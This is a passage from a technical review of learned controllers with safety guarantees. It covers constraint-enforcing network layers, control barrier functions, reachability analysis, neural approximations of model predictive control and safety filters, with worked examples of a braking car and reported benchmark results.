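HardNet-Aff's cost was 45% lower than the quadratic program's, and neither violated a constraint. Its cost was 8% higher than that of the penalty-trained policy, which did violate constraints. Unlike the quadratic program, HardNet-Aff needs training, which took about six hours.

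Only part of the improvement comes from handling the obstacles better. In one trajectory from the first version of the paper, the nominal controller had a cost of 563 and a plain network had a cost of 372, though both ignored the obstacles. The nominal controller was therefore far from optimal to begin with, and a quadratic program wrapped around a better one would probably have done better too. But in the same trajectory the program raised the nominal controller's cost from 563 to 924, which suggests that its short-sighted corrections also added substantially to the cost.

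In that first version, adding the layer to a plain network only after training more than tripled the cost, as noted in the comparison of learned solvers. Min and colleagues found that the result was less predictable when the network was first trained with a penalty. The cost after late projection then averaged 3,297, with a standard deviation of 5,623 over five runs, although the one trajectory they plot had a cost of only 544. A single run with a very high cost could explain all three figures. Late projection probably raises the cost because it pushes the vehicle off the path it learned and into states it did not encounter in training.

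### Three obstacles and limited actuators

The HardNet test has two barrier functions and two actions, and doesn't limit the accelerations. Adding such limits would give the constraint matrix more rows than the vehicle has actions, which HardNet-Aff cannot handle. Zhao and colleagues built a harder test for CAffNet, with more constraints than actions. Their unicycle takes its forward speed and turning rate directly as actions, with a top speed of 1 m/s and a maximum turning rate of 0.5 radians per second. It has to avoid three polygonal obstacles and stay within a rectangular area and a range of headings. Together, these requirements make 13 linear constraints on the two actions, and CAffNet has to consider 91 subsets of these constraints.

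A robot is outside a polygon if it is beyond at least one edge, so the obvious function to use is the largest of the distances beyond each edge. That function has kinks where the nearest edge changes, so Zhao and colleagues replace it with a smooth function that never exceeds it. With their settings, this enlarges the obstacles by up to 16 to 18 centimetres, which leaves the robot a little less space.

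CAffNet violated no constraints and reached the neighbourhood of the goal. A penalty-trained network and HardNet, also trained with a penalty, each violated 2.6% of the constraints and hit obstacles. But CAffNet's average cost was 862,000, compared with 438,000 for the penalty-trained network and 451,000 for HardNet. Some of the increase is unavoidable, since a robot that drives through obstacles can take a shorter route. It is unclear how much, because no other controller in the test stayed safe. CAffNet's cost also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 229,000.

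CAffNet's commands can also jump, and the safety theorem above doesn't cover this case. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem using Filippov solutions, a standard way to define motion when commands are discontinuous. At a jump, the system may move as if it applied any weighted average of the commands on either side. Those commands all satisfy the barrier condition, and so does every weighted average of them, because the condition is linear in the action. The state therefore stays in the safe set.

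### Scaling to large fleets

Training through a barrier condition takes a lot of computation because the layer runs at every time step of every simulated trajectory. Li and colleagues write that earlier work on this kind of training typically handled at most 16 state variables. Their method handled 1,200 state variables and 400 actions, and their examples include a fleet of 100 quadcopters.

Li and colleagues compute the projection much as Πnet does, but save computation mainly on the gradient. Πnet solves a linear system to get the gradient. Li and colleagues drop the term in that system that describes how each step of the search depends on the previous one, so there is no system left to solve. The resulting gradient is approximate, which affects how well the policy learns but not whether its actions satisfy the barrier condition. As with Πnet, the actions satisfy that condition only to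 within a tolerance.

Their convergence proof for training requires the constraint matrix to have full row rank, as HardNet-Aff does, so there can be no more barrier constraints than actions. A fleet of 100 vehicles with a separate constraint for every pair would need 4,950 constraints, far more than its 400 actions. The method might still work there, but the proof wouldn't apply.

### Where barrier functions come from

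All of these methods assume a valid barrier function is already known. For simple systems, an engineer can derive one by hand, as with the car's stopping distance or the higher-order remedy.

Reachability analysis computes one instead. Let ℓ(s) measure how far state s is from breaking a limit, such as the distance to the wall. For each starting state, the computation finds the smallest value ℓ will take if the controller acts as well as possible. If the car brakes fully, it stops after v²/10 metres, so its smallest distance from the wall is d − v²/10, the same margin as in the hand calculation. The result is also the best available, because its safe set contains every state from which the system can remain safe.

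When no formula exists, a computer can find this function H by repeatedly applying

H(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over u of H(s′)},

where s′ is the state that follows s after action u. A state is only as safe as its present distance from the limit and the best state the controller can reach next. The difficulty is the number of states. With 100 grid values for each state variable, the car needs 10,000 grid points, the five-variable unicycle in HardNet's test needs 10 billion, and a quadcopter with 12 state variables needs 10²⁴.

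A neural network can approximate the function without a grid. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains one on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The network scores state-action pairs, so the controller can judge an action without a model that predicts where it leads. One of the paper's training methods uses reinforcement learning to make the network satisfy an equation like the one above. This method needs no prior knowledge, but the learning error may be unbounded, so the result has no formal guarantee. Another method starts from an expert controller already known to be safe. If the learning error has a known bound, tightening the constraints can compensate for it and recover the guarantee.

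### Checking a learned barrier

A learned barrier function can separate safe positions from collisions and still be invalid. Suppose a network learns h = d − v²/12 for the car, slightly overestimating the brakes. Every state with h ≥ 0 is on the correct side of the wall. But where h = 0, the barrier condition requires braking at 6 m/s², which the car cannot do. At 10 m/s, the function would let the car get within 8.3 metres of the wall, too close to stop before hitting it.

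A full check has to establish two facts:

- no state with h ≥ 0 breaks a limit
- every state with h ≥ 0 has a permitted action that satisfies the barrier condition.

The second fact is easier to check when the permitted actions form a box or another bounded set with linear limits. Because ḣ is linear in the action, its largest value occurs at a corner of the set, so the checker only has to try the corners. It must then show that c(s), the sum of αh and the largest possible ḣ at state s, is non-negative throughout the safe set.

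Testing sample states isn't enough, since c could be negative between them. A grid of samples can prove that c is never negative in the safe set if c changes by at most L times the distance moved. If every safe state lies within a distance r of some grid point, and c is at least L·r at all those points, then c cannot be negative anywhere in the safe set. But the grids must be as enormous as those used in reachability analysis, and often finer, because L can be large for a neural network.

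Formal verifiers check whole regions of inputs at once. Min and Azizan divide them into two groups. Constraint-based verifiers encode the network as a set of equations and search for a counterexample. They usually give a definite answer, but Min and Azizan wrote in 2025 that these verifiers had not scaled to practical networks. Abstraction-based verifiers calculate a range that must contain the network's outputs. Any property they confirm is true, but they often fail to confirm true ones.

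Researchers developed a formal verifier called Reluplex to check the safety properties of the aircraft advisories described earlier. The original work divided the advisory task among 45 networks to fit the hardware's computing limits. Those safety properties concern only the network's outputs. A barrier function is harder to verify because its condition also involves the network's derivatives and the equations of motion. A learned barrier therefore makes most sense when the system has few state variables or when an independent method can bound the learning error.

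### Braking too early

Even a valid barrier function can make a system overcautious. The constant α determines how soon the function intervenes. The table shows this for the car at 10 m/s, when it needs 10 metres to stop.

| α | Distance at which braking must begin | Acceleration limit at 12 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 m | −4.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 20 m | −4 m/s² |
| 5 | 12 m | 0 m/s² |
| 10 | 11 m | 5 m/s² |

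All four settings keep the ideal car safe. A large α lets the car drive normally for longer but leaves less room for delays and model errors. No single value suits every situation, and engineers often choose one by trial and error.

In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao and colleagues multiply αh by a factor that a second network chooses for each state. This network is trained together with the policy. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the factor has no effect, so the system still cannot leave the set. On a simple test system, the jointly trained policies had the lowest average cost and ran faster than a quadratic program with fixed settings.

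The guarantee assumes that the learned constraint always leaves at least one permitted action, but the design doesn't ensure this. The second network's output is unconstrained, so its factor could become negative. For the car, a negative factor would require the margin to grow, but even full braking only keeps it constant, so no action would be permitted. Forcing the factor to stay positive would prevent this particular failure.

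A larger α or a learned factor only changes how the system behaves inside the safe set. If the set is too small, as in the version where the car must stay 20 metres from the wall, enlarging it requires a better barrier function.

### Safe but stuck

A barrier function keeps a system safe but doesn't make it reach its goal. Suppose a robot on a plane controls its velocity directly and has to reach the origin. A disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at [3; 0]. At position s, the nominal controller sets the velocity to −s, which points straight at the origin. At [4; 0], the point on the disc's edge farthest from the origin, this velocity is [−4; 0], which would take the robot into the disc. The barrier condition there forbids any movement to the left, and the permitted velocity closest to [−4; 0] is zero, so the robot stops and never reaches the origin.

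In this example, few robots would get stuck, because a robot slightly off the line slides around the disc. But if the nominal controller corrects sideways errors five times as strongly, so that it outputs [−s₁; −5s₂], the sideways correction pulls the robot back behind the obstacle faster than it can slide away. Any robot that starts on the edge of the disc within about 41 degrees of [4; 0] then ends up stuck at that point. Without the obstacle, the same nominal controller would bring the robot to the origin from every start.

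Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) call such points undesired equilibria in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. They say a barrier filter can also cause endless loops and unbounded trajectories. Around a single obstacle, no filter with a linear nominal controller can remove these equilibria entirely. At best, one remains and it is unstable, so the slightest disturbance frees the robot.

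To fix this, they train the nominal controller together with α and the weights used to measure the size of changes to the action. The training objective penalises trajectories that stay far from the goal, including those where the robot gets stuck. Every update keeps the nominal controller stable, meaning it would still reach the goal if there were no obstacles.

The experiments used a robot that controls its velocity in a plane. With one circular obstacle, the initial controller had a resting point that trapped the robot if it started nearby. After training, all the plotted trajectories reached the goal. With five elliptical obstacles, the initial controller had three such traps. Training left some resting points but made all of them unstable, and the robot reached the goal from every sampled start.

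The proof covers only the stability of the nominal controller during training. The traps disappeared in these simulations, but the proof doesn't cover that result. The method so far applies only to linear systems with linear nominal controllers. Policies trained through a constraint layer receive a similar signal, because a stuck vehicle accumulates cost throughout the simulation. This may be why CAffNet's robot reached the neighbourhood of its goal when the layer was active in training and got stuck when it wasn't.

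## Can a network replace model predictive control?

A barrier function keeps future states within the constraints by limiting the current action, but someone has to find the function first. Model predictive control (MPC) instead plans ahead at every step. It handles constraints directly, but has to solve an optimisation problem before each action. A network could return an action much faster, but whether it can keep MPC's guarantee depends on where that guarantee comes from.

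### The planning problem

At each step, the controller measures the state s and looks for a plan of N actions u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on. It solves

minimise Σ ℓ(sⱼ, uⱼ) + V(s_N), summed over j = 0, …, N − 1,

subject to these constraints:

- the plan starts at the measured state, s₀ = s, and follows the model, sⱼ₊₁ = f(sⱼ, uⱼ)
- every planned state and action stays within its limits
- the last state, s_N, lies in a terminal set T.

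The stage cost ℓ might combine the squared distance from a target with the effort used, and the terminal cost V approximates the cost of what happens after the plan ends. The number of steps N is called the horizon. The controller applies only u₀, measures the new state and solves the problem again.

### A plan that ends too soon

Leaving out the terminal set can cause a crash. In the earlier example, a car is 8 metres from a wall at 10 m/s, and even full braking at 5 m/s² can't prevent a crash. The controller has no terminal set. It plans three steps of 0.1 seconds, and its objective penalises any departure from 10 m/s.

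Coasting for 0.3 seconds would leave the car 5 metres from the wall. This plan breaks no limit and incurs no penalty, so the controller coasts. It does the same when the car is 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 metres from the wall. At 2 metres, the planning problem has no solution, because the car would travel 2.8 metres within the horizon even under full braking. The car hits the wall at about 8.9 m/s if it brakes fully from that point, or at 10 m/s if it never brakes. Full braking from the start would have reduced the impact speed to 4.5 m/s.

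A horizon of 20 steps would fix this, because it would cover the two seconds the car takes to stop from 10 m/s. A terminal set also fixes it, with only three steps, by requiring the plan to end in a state with d ≥ v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. At 8 metres, no plan meets this condition. Even full braking for 0.3 seconds leaves the car 5.2 metres from the wall at 8.5 m/s, when it would need 7.2 metres to stop.

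At 11 metres, the best plan is to coast for one step and brake fully for two. Coasting for two steps would violate the terminal condition. The car therefore coasts to 10 metres, brakes fully from there and stops at the wall.

### Why one feasible plan leads to the next

Recursive feasibility means that if a feasible plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. The standard proof needs a terminal law κ, a simple rule that gives a permitted action for every state in T and keeps the state in T. For the car, κ is full braking. The proof also needs T to lie within the state limits.

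Suppose the current plan is feasible. The controller applies u₀, and the system moves to s₁ as predicted. The next plan drops u₀, keeps the remaining actions and adds κ(s_N) at the end. The kept actions lead through the same states as in the old plan, which satisfy the constraints. The added action is permitted and leads to another state in T. The shifted plan is therefore feasible, and the same argument applies at the next step. For the car at 11 metres, the planned accelerations are [0, −5, −5] m/s². One step later, the shifted plan is [−5, −5, −5] m/s².

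A condition on the cost also brings the system to its target:

V(f(s, κ(s))) − V(s) ≤ −ℓ(s, κ(s)) for every s in T.

The terminal cost then drops by at least the stage cost of the added action, so the shifted plan's total cost is lower than the old plan's by at least ℓ(s₀, u₀). The total can't fall below zero, so the stage costs must shrink to zero, and the system settles where they are zero.

If the model is exact, any feasible plan keeps the system within its limits. The proof does not require the plan to be optimal, which helps a learned controller because it will rarely find the exact optimum.

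A poor plan can still stop the system from settling. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, work out how poor it can be. Let r be the distance from the target, and suppose the learned plan is always feasible and costs at most ηr² + β more than the best plan. Suppose also that the stage cost is at least qr², with q > η, and that the best plan's cost lies between ar² and br². Then the system ends up within

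√(β / (a(1 − ρ))), where ρ = 1 − (q − η)/b,

of the target. With a = 1, b = 2, q = 1, η = 0.5 and β = 0.01, this distance is 0.2. The bound on the extra cost must hold at every state in the region where the system operates. A statistical bound that holds for 99% of sampled states isn't enough, as Wang and colleagues point out, because the controller may steer the system into the other 1%.

### The cost of solving at every step

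With nonlinear dynamics, the planning problem is generally nonconvex, and the time needed to solve it can vary a lot. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a numerical solver on four simulated systems. The solver averaged between 12 and 35 milliseconds per decision, but on a robot arm the standard deviation was 270 milliseconds. An occasional very long solve is harder to handle than a slow average, because the robot keeps moving while the solver runs.

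In an earlier test, described in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) controlled a simulated chemical reactor by planning 180 steps ahead, each 0.1 seconds long. Computing the plan at each step took 0.71 seconds on average, about seven times the length of the step.

Explicit MPC moves this work offline. It applies mainly to linear systems with linear constraints and a linear or quadratic cost. The possible states divide into regions according to which constraints hold with equality, and within each region the best action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. Take the system s′ = s + u with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 and the cost (s + u)² + u². Without the limits on u, the best action is −s/2. The limits create three regions: u = 1 when s is below −2, u = −s/2 when s is between −2 and 2, and u = −1 when s is above 2. At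 run time, the controller only has to find the region containing the current state and apply its formula.

The problem is that, in the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inequality constraints, which itself grows with the horizon (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*). In a plan with one action per step, each action can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between. A plan of N steps therefore has up to 3ᴺ combinations, which is 59,049 for 10 steps and about 3.5 billion for 20. Many combinations never occur, but Tabas and Zhang warn that the memory needed can be prohibitive even for modest problems.

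A network's size, by contrast, is up to the designer. The one that Hertneck and colleagues trained for the reactor has about 2,800 parameters.

### Imitating an expert that tolerates mistakes

The most direct way to learn an MPC controller is to solve the planning problem offline for many states and train a network to reproduce the first action of each plan. The network will make small errors, and these can violate the constraints when the original plans run right up to the limits.

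Hertneck and colleagues therefore use a robust MPC as the expert. It plans within limits tight enough that the real system stays within the true limits as long as every action is within η of the expert's. Suppose the network's braking command can differ from the expert's by up to 0.5 m/s². The expert can then command at most 4.5 m/s², so that the network's command never exceeds 5. When the expert commands 4.5 m/s², the car might brake at only 4, as on the wet road described earlier, so the terminal set has to be d ≥ v²/8.

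Hertneck and colleagues still have to show that the network's error stays below η, which they do by random testing. Each test starts from a random state and lets the network control the system until it reaches the terminal set. The run passes only if the network stays within η of the expert at every state. Each test covers a whole run, so it accounts for where the network steers the system, which a test of separate states would not.

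If a share m of p independent runs pass, Hoeffding's inequality implies with confidence 1 − δ that the true chance of passing is at least

m − √(ln(2/δ) / (2p)).

Suppose an engineer wants 99% confidence that the chance of passing is at least 99%, and every run passes. The square root must then be at most 0.01, so p must be at least ln(200)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500 runs. Raising the required chance to 99.9% takes about 2.65 million runs.

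Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary when nearly all of them pass. If the true chance of passing were below 99%, the chance of n passes in a row would be below 0.99ⁿ, which falls under 1% at n = 459. So 459 runs without a failure would justify the same claim as 26,500 runs under Hoeffding's inequality.

In the reactor test, the procedure stopped after 34,980 runs, of which 99.87% passed. Hertneck and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that the controller is stable and respects its limits from at least 99% of random starting states. The inequality they use assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, but their procedure keeps adding runs until the bound holds, which gives it more chances to succeed by luck. This hardly matters here, because only about 45 runs failed, and a true failure rate of 1% would have produced about 350 failures.

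The network took 3 milliseconds to compute each action instead of 0.71 seconds. Producing it took about 500 hours on a four-core computer, including the time to compute 1.6 million expert solutions, for a system with only two state variables. The published formula also tightens the limits on the planned states by about 27% at the end of the 180 steps, even though the network's error could be at most 0.0051 on a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2.

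Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the same approach in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*. They fix the permitted error in advance, then alternate between training the network and checking it until it stays within that error with the required probability.

### Replacing random tests with coverage

Alsmeier and colleagues replace the random tests with a deterministic condition. Suppose the network's error is at most e at every training state, and the actions of the expert and the network change by at most L₁ and L₂ times the distance moved. Then the error is at most ε at any state within

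(ε − e) / (L₁ + L₂)

of a training state. If the training states are dense enough, this covers every state the system can reach.

With ε = 0.1, e = 0.05 and L₁ + L₂ = 10, the permitted distance is 0.005. For a system with four state variables, each ranging over an interval of length 1, a grid that dense has 100 million points. At 0.71 seconds per solution, one computer would need more than two years to label them.

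The formula also requires the nearby training state to lie in the same smooth region of the expert's policy. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a dense grid alone doesn't ensure this, because the regions can have any shape. The certificate also depends on an accurate estimate of L₁, but the methods they suggest for estimating it, such as finite differences, can miss the steepest part of a policy.

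Their tightening can also become severe, because it assumes that the model can amplify an error by a fixed factor at each step. If that factor is 1.1, the allowance after 20 steps is 57 times the one-step error, and if it is 1.5, about 6,600 times. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an earlier method of this general kind would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on their reactor, which no network could achieve.

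### Training through the model

Differentiable predictive control (DPC) trains a network without expert solutions. A program simulates the policy through a known model for N steps, adds up the planning cost and penalties for broken limits, and differentiates the total with respect to the network's parameters. In the car example, braking 1 m/s² harder during the first 0.1 seconds leaves the car 2.5 centimetres further from the wall after 0.3 seconds. The gradient used to update the network accounts for this effect.

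DPC replaces the solver's hard constraints with penalties, so the trained policy has no guarantee. Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, try to supply one without adding a filter. After ordinary DPC training, they train further to satisfy a barrier condition for sampled steps. With h non-negative on the safe set and 0 < η ≤ 1, the condition is

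R(s) = h(s′) − (1 − η)h(s) > 0,

where s′ is the state that the policy reaches next. As in the grid test for barrier functions, a limit L on how fast R can change extends the result from each training state s to a ball of radius R(s)/L around it. If these balls cover every safe state that the system can reach, the policy never leaves the safe set. The bounds must be valid and the model exact.

Wu and Drgoňa also argue that a finite number of training runs is enough for such a cover. They use the Heine–Borel theorem, by which any collection of open sets that covers a closed and bounded region includes a finite number that still cover it. But the argument starts by giving every safe state a ball, which assumes that the policy already satisfies the condition everywhere. Retraining on more data also changes the policy and therefore the size of every existing ball. They describe the theorem as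 an existence result and leave explicit bounds on the number of samples to future work. The practical part is the coverage check, which becomes computationally demanding for the same reason as the grid test.

Their experiments show that the training works well, but they don't establish coverage:

| System | Training set | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, 10% of map squares blocked | 1,000 maps | No violations on 1,000 new maps |
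| Unstable linear system, two state variables | 100 starting states | No violations in 1,000 runs |
| Linearised quadcopter, 12 state variables | 16 starting states | All 2,000 runs stabilised |

With only 50 starting states, 3.6% of runs on the unstable system failed to converge, and some diverged severely. The quadcopter result is the most striking, but also the furthest from what the theorem covers. If the safe states filled a 12-dimensional cube, 16 balls could cover it only if each had a radius of at least 77% of the cube's side. The test results are statistical evidence, and no violations in 1,000 independent runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

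Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control from Optimization for Dynamic Target Tracking*, similarly trained a policy to keep a moving target in view while avoiding obstacles, and ran it on two real robots. Optimising the cost alone could produce a policy that barely moved the robot, so they had the policy imitate a conventional planner at first and gradually phased the imitation out. In simulation, each control cycle took 4.25 to 5.63 milliseconds.

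Before each action, their system checks whether the planned path leads to a collision within the next second and, if so, switches to a conventional planner. This check has no terminal condition, so it has the same weakness as the car's short horizon. It is adequate for a slow robot that can stop within about a second, but not for a car at 10 m/s.

### Making the whole plan feasible

A constraint layer can enforce the planning constraints directly. The shifted-plan proof of MPC's guarantee requires a feasible plan, not an optimal one, so a network with such a layer can have the same guarantee without matching an expert.

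Tabas and Zhang showed in 2022 how to do this for linear systems with their gauge map. Every planned state must lie in an invariant set that has been shrunk to leave room for disturbances. If the invariant set is −5 ≤ s ≤ 5 and a disturbance can move the state by 0.1, planned states must stay between −4.9 and 4.9. The real state then stays between −5 and 5, where another feasible plan exists. This guarantee holds for any network parameters, as long as the linear model is right, the disturbances stay within their bound, and the layer has a valid anchor point.

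The method was tested on a system with three state variables, two actions and a five-step plan. The network's plans had objective values 0.7% above the optimum on average and took 1.5 milliseconds to compute. Plans from a network with an orthogonal projection layer were 1.0% above it and took 24 milliseconds, because that network solved a quadratic program each time. The main difficulty for larger systems is finding the invariant set in advance.

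Nonlinear dynamics make the feasible set nonconvex, which rules out the gauge map, but HardNet++, the damped iterative layer, can still handle this case. Goertzen and colleagues used it to steer a simulated unicycle past an elliptical obstacle with a 10-step plan. The network outputs the states and actions, 50 numbers in all, which must satisfy 30 equations of motion, 40 limits on the actions and 10 obstacle constraints. The table compares the network's plans from 100 random starts with those from the solver IPOPT.

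| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average extra cost | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Largest extra cost | 18% | 122% | 123% |
| Largest error in the equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Largest violation of an action limit | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation of the obstacle constraint | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ found much better plans than the other two networks. Its obstacle violations are small, but they are for the planned positions, and the vehicle's actual violations could be larger. When a plan doesn't satisfy the equations of motion exactly, its actions take the vehicle somewhere slightly different, and the differences can add up over 10 steps. DC3's plans don't have this problem because they satisfy the equations exactly. Replanning at every step limits this error, and in the one closed-loop run that Goertzen and colleagues plot,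 the vehicle avoids the obstacle and nearly follows the optimal path.

The planning problem in this test has no terminal set and doesn't need one, because the unicycle controls its speed directly and can stop at once. Standing still is therefore always a feasible continuation. A vehicle with momentum would need a terminal condition, which the layer would also have to enforce. Even then, the shifted-plan proof requires a plan that is actually feasible, and HardNet++ only approaches feasibility. Goertzen and colleagues report no running times for the layer's 500 steps.

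### Keeping the previous plan as a backup

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because the controller only has to simulate the actions and see whether every limit holds. If the network's plan fails, the controller can still use the shifted version of the previous plan, which is provably feasible. Clement and colleagues base their method, Seq-AMPC, on this idea, which they take from earlier work by Hose and colleagues. The idea is closely related to predictive safety filters.

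At each step, a recurrent network proposes a complete plan, generating the actions one after another as it simulates the states they lead to. The controller uses the proposal if it is feasible and its cost exceeds the backup's by no more than a small tolerance. Otherwise it uses the backup. On the robot arm, the controller used only 4.4% of the proposals without the tolerance, partly because near the target even tiny differences in cost led to rejection. With the tolerance, it used 97.1%. The tolerance is at most 90% of the previous step's stage cost. Shifting a plan removes that entire stage cost, so the total cost still falls by at least 10% of it at every step, and the system still converges.

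This gives the same guarantee as MPC for any network, however badly trained. The limits hold and the system reaches its target, provided that the model is exact, the terminal set is valid and a feasible plan exists at the start. Clement and colleagues established that the terminal set is valid for the vehicle and the robot arm. They only checked it on dense samples for the quadcopter and the chain of masses, so the guarantee for those two systems still depends on the set being valid.

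They tested three trained networks on each system, with 3,000 runs per network. The last two columns give the average time per decision on a single processor core.

| System | States, actions, plan steps | Proposals used | Extra cost over MPC | Seq-AMPC | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 10, 3, 10 | 99.1% | 0.10% | 0.36 ms | 21.6 ms |
| Chain of masses | 9, 3, 10 | 98.7% | 0.02% | 0.32 ms | 29.0 ms |
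| Vehicle with obstacles | 4, 2, 20 | 98.3% | 0.02% | 0.46 ms | 12.2 ms |
| Robot arm | 14, 7, 20 | 97.2% | 0.26% | 0.38 ms | 35.3 ms |

Every run with the backup reached its target without breaking a limit, while between 0.6% and 7.0% of runs without it broke one. The speed comparison is fairer than many for learned solvers, because the network runs without a GPU and doesn't solve a large batch of problems at once.

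The network contributed less in these runs than the table suggests. Each run began with a plan from the numerical solver, and simply following that plan, with the terminal law added at the end, gave a control cost at most 1.6% higher than MPC's. On the robot arm, following the plan matched MPC, so the network made the result slightly worse. The network helps more when the starting plan is poor. When Clement and colleagues repeated the test with deliberately inefficient starting plans, following them gave costs 11% to 71% higher than MPC's, and using the network reduced that excess to between 0.1% and 5.3%.

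Training took at most 1.7 GPU hours per network and used no expert actions. Clement and colleagues still used the solver to filter the sampled starting states, keeping those with a feasible plan.

### What a replacement gives up

The table compares the options when the model is exact. The times come from different systems and computers, so they only indicate the scale.

| Controller | Guarantee | Time per action | Memory | A changed constraint | Unfamiliar states |
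|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with a solver | Limits hold from any state with a feasible plan | 12–35 ms on average, sometimes far longer | Small | Edit the problem | Solves them like any other |
| Explicit MPC | Same as MPC | A table search | Can grow exponentially | Recompute the regions | Exact within the computed range |
| Imitation of a robust MPC | Holds for most starts, with high confidence | 3 ms | Fixed by the network | New expert data and training | None outside the tested range |
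| DPC | None without a coverage check | One network pass | Fixed by the network | Retrain, unless the constraint is an input | None without coverage |
| Gauge map on the plan | Same as MPC, for linear systems | 1.5 ms | Network and invariant set | New invariant set, perhaps retraining | Feasible within the invariant set |
| Network with a backup plan | Same as MPC, after a feasible start | 0.3–0.5 ms | Network and one plan | Edit the check; the backup may fail | Uses the backup if the proposal fails |

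A network trained to imitate a solver can fail completely in states its training examples don't cover. On the robot arm, Clement and colleagues trained two networks to copy the solver's plans, and neither ever reached the target. The training examples all started with the arm at rest, so the networks never learned to begin a plan with the arm moving. The same recurrent network, trained through the model instead, succeeded in 91% of runs without a backup. Its training loss also covered the state after the first action, when the arm was already moving.

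MPC was more sensitive to measurement errors than the network in tests by Clement and colleagues. Adding small errors to the arm's measured joint positions and velocities lowered MPC's success rate by 49 percentage points. The network without a backup kept its 91% success rate with errors ten times as large. The shifted-plan proof assumes that the controller knows the true state, so neither result is guaranteed.

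A solver still has its clearest advantage when constraints change. If a new obstacle appears, an engineer can add it to the planning problem, and the next solve will take it into account. For a network with a backup, the engineer can just as easily add the obstacle to the check on its plans, but the stored backup plan may pass through it. If the network's new plan also fails the check, the controller has no feasible plan, even though a solver might still find one. When both plans fail, Clement and colleagues' program tries the numerical solver once. It never had to do so in their tests, where the obstacles stayed in place.

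## Can a safety filter make any policy safe?

The backup plans in the last section kept a robot safe however poor its network's own plans were. A safety filter does the same for any policy. The policy proposes an action u_prop, and the filter applies the nearest action from which a safe continuation still exists:

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² subject to f(s, u) ∈ S.

Here f(s, u) is the next state, and S is a set of recoverable states, from which permitted actions can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

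Every state in S has at least one action that leads back into S, so a system that starts there can always stay there, whatever the policy proposes. Those proposals can come from an untrained network or a human driver. But the system has to start in S, and the filter's model has to be right. No filter can keep the car from hitting the wall if it is 8 metres away and moving towards it at 10 m/s. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds practical requirements, including up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds and a fallback for when the filter's optimisation fails.

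The barrier quadratic program is one such filter, but it needs a barrier function that describes S. The filters below use other methods to check whether a state is recoverable.

### Searching for a backup plan

A predictive safety filter looks for a safe continuation by planning. An early version, in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), applies the learned action if it finds a plan that ends in a safe terminal set, and otherwise follows the previous plan. The version that Schoellig and colleagues describe can also adjust the action. At each step it does the following:

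1. It measures the state and receives the proposal u_prop.
2. Among all N-step plans that follow the model, respect the limits and end in the terminal set, it finds one whose first action is closest to u_prop.
3. It applies that first action.

The filter has the same constraints as MPC, so recursive feasibility follows from the same shifted plan. Only the objective differs, because the filter doesn't try to reach a target. If the solver finds no new plan, the controller in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) follows the rest of its last plan into the terminal set, where a local controller takes over.

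Suppose the car's policy always proposes coasting at 10 m/s. The filter plans 30 steps of 0.1 seconds, and its terminal set contains only states in which the car has stopped before the wall. At 11 metres or more from the wall, the filter allows coasting, because after one step the car will still have the 10 metres it needs to stop. At 10.6 metres, coasting for one step would leave only 9.6 metres, so the filter brakes at 2 m/s², the gentlest braking that still allows the car to stop in time.

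The plan lets a very small terminal set protect a much larger region. But if the plan is too short, the filter intervenes unnecessarily. A 20-step plan is only just long enough for the car to stop from 10 m/s, so the filter would apply full braking at that speed even if the wall were a kilometre away.

### Computing the safe states in advance

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does the search before deployment. It computes the function H(s) described earlier, the margin that the best possible controller can keep from state s. To allow for disturbances, the computation treats them as an opponent who answers every action u with the worst disturbance w within known bounds:

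H(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over u of min over w of H(s′)}.

As before, ℓ(s) is the current distance from the limit and s′ is the next state. For a car that may encounter the wet road described earlier, the recoverable states are again those with d ≥ v²/8.

At run time, a simple filter looks up H for the current state. It lets the policy act while H is well above zero and applies the best available action when H gets close to zero. The filter can also use H as a barrier function to make smaller corrections.

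Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, extend the method to limits that a system may exceed briefly, such as the recommended operating range of a battery. They add a state variable that tracks how much of a fixed time budget the system has used. On a grid with 100 values per variable, the extra variable makes the computation 100 times larger.

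### Switching to a trusted controller

Engineers often have a simple controller they trust, such as one that stops a vehicle or returns a robot to a safe place. Model predictive shielding uses it as a backup. Before each action, it simulates the policy for one step and the backup controller after that. If the simulated path respects the limits and ends in a terminal set, the policy's action is applied. Otherwise the backup acts. This takes a simulation but no optimisation, though the correction is cruder. For the coasting car at 10.6 metres, the backup brakes at 5 m/s², while the predictive filter needed only 2 m/s².

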